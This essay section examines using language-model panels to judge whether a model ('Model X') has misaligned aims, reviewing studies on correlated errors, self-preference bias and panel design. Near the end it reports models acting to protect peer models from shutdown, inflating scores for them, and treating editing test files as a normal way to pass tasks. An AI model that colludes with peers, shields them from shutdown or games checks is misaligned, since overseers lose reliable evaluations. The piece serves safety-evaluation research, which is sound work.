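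Finally, they compared the model panels with people. In an earlier study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help someone write malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. But the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel, and nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

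The models' probabilities were also similar to those of SaferAI's experts, but their estimates of quantities sometimes differed. For the number of criminal groups using the most capable AI system, the experts' median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In a third comparison, on sea level rise from melting ice sheets, the models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts' median.

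None of these tests involved a model's aims. A panel estimating an agent's success rate can look at the known success rates of similar agents, whereas a panel judging Model X's aims has no list of other commercial models' true aims. The largest error on one of the hacking sets came when an agent did better than every agent the panel had seen, which suggests the panels are less reliable without close comparisons.

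### Personas are not separate experts

Five personas running on one model are not equivalent to five independent experts. On SaferAI's questions, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these figures were 0.5 and 4.4. A reader given only the final answers from a single-model panel would see near-perfect agreement, even though using another model would have changed the answers by several points.

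A much larger experiment found the same lack of variety. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas with expertise in economics and had them answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. The personas' median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, but using personas brought no measurable gain over running the model without them. The standard deviation of their forecasts for the next year's inflation was typically 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among people. Organisers of a panel on Model X should therefore count all personas run on one model as one panellist.

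Agreement between models and people can also be misleading, because models learn from what people write. Suppose alignment researchers have published many papers assuming that current models can't disguise their behaviour in tests. A model trained on those papers may reproduce that assumption and give the same 2%. The two cybersecurity studies were published after the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the models could not have copied those experts' answers, but they could have learned the same assumptions from the same security reports. The ice-sheet study was old enough that its results could have been in the models' training data.

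### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, in 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

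Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

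Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. The results for 400 pairs of answers were:

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
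| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Those six and the five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Adding weaker models to the six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges and slightly improved accuracy. But the three strongest models did best because they made so few errors, even though they shared most of them. On a second set of questions, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Questions about a model's aims are probably more like the second set, since there is little reason to think that any current model answers them correctly 93% of the time.

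Human experts are not independent either. The correlation of 0.56 is about the same as the 0.55 that Kallen and Cooke found on a nuclear-safety panel, though they measured it differently. In Kohli's study, however, groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones. More capable models may not close this gap, because they shared more of their errors in all these comparisons.

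Weighting the models by their scores on seed questions only partly helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke-style weights to a panel of language models and found the weights most useful when some models were unreliable in particular subjects. But weights can't correct a mistake that every model makes. In Kohli's tests, the standard weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

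### When a panellist is related to Model X

A developer may want to use its own models as panellists so that confidential transcripts stay inside the company. But those models are likely to share training data, graders and habits with Model X. If training taught both models to treat editing a test file as a normal way to finish a task, the panellist may not flag it when Model X does it.

Experiments on simpler judgments show this kind of error. Goel and colleagues had models mark answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Llama had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Across all nine judges, models scored higher if they tended to make the same mistakes as the judge, even after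 the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

The bias also appears in subjective judgments. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, excluded models' own answers and still found that judges gave answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Much of this family preference seems to come from familiarity, since controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced it by 61%.

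Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier output. So a model should not review its own transcripts in the conversation that produced them.

A language model on the panel might also have a stake in the verdict. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being instructed to. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, lists inflating scores as one of the methods. If Model X has misaligned aims, a related model that shares them could have a reason to call Model X safe.

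Excluding the developer's models removes the most obvious conflict of interest but may leave many of the errors that panellists share. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The organisers should instead test candidate panellists on models with planted aims and choose ones that miss different cases. A language model can answer hundreds of these seed questions, whereas a person may tire after 20. As with a human panel, the test models have to be new.

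### Uses that survive these limits

Language models are most useful where people can check what they produce. Lorenz and Fritz found an example in SaferAI's question about ransom payments. The worksheet put the share of victims who pay at 30% and their average payment at $550,000. It did not make clear whether the average ransom to be estimated should include victims who pay nothing. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

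The organisers of a panel on Model X could try out their question in the same way before showing it to any human expert. If some models count a habit as an aim and others don't, the definition needs more work. The organisers should read the models' reasoning as well as their final explanations, because Opus 4.1 never mentioned the $165,000 in its explanations. They should also look at the first-round answers, because one Opus persona that had read the ransom question correctly lowered its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after learning it was an outlier.

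Models can also look for missing arguments. Barrett and colleagues recommend automated searches for doubts about a safety case, alongside human challengers. For Model X, the organisers could ask several models for reasons why a clean audit might be misleading, or for tests missing from the evidence file. An expert can judge each suggestion on its merits, so it doesn't matter much whether the models are independent or well calibrated. But models with shared blind spots may all miss an important argument, so the search can't replace the outside challenger.

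Organisers can rerun a model panel with parts of the file removed to find out which evidence the human experts should examine most closely. Suppose the panel gives a 6% probability of misaligned aims with the full file, 6% without the findings from inside the network, and 20% without one audit. The experts should then examine that audit closely to judge how much weight it deserves, since the jump from 6% to 20% shows only how much the models relied on it.

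The human experts should record their first private estimates before they see anything the models have written, because a fluent argument from a model could anchor them as easily as one from a senior colleague. If the organisers also ask the models for a probability, they should publish it separately and leave it out of the pooled result. Otherwise, a developer could outvote a panel of ten people by adding 50 copies of its own model.
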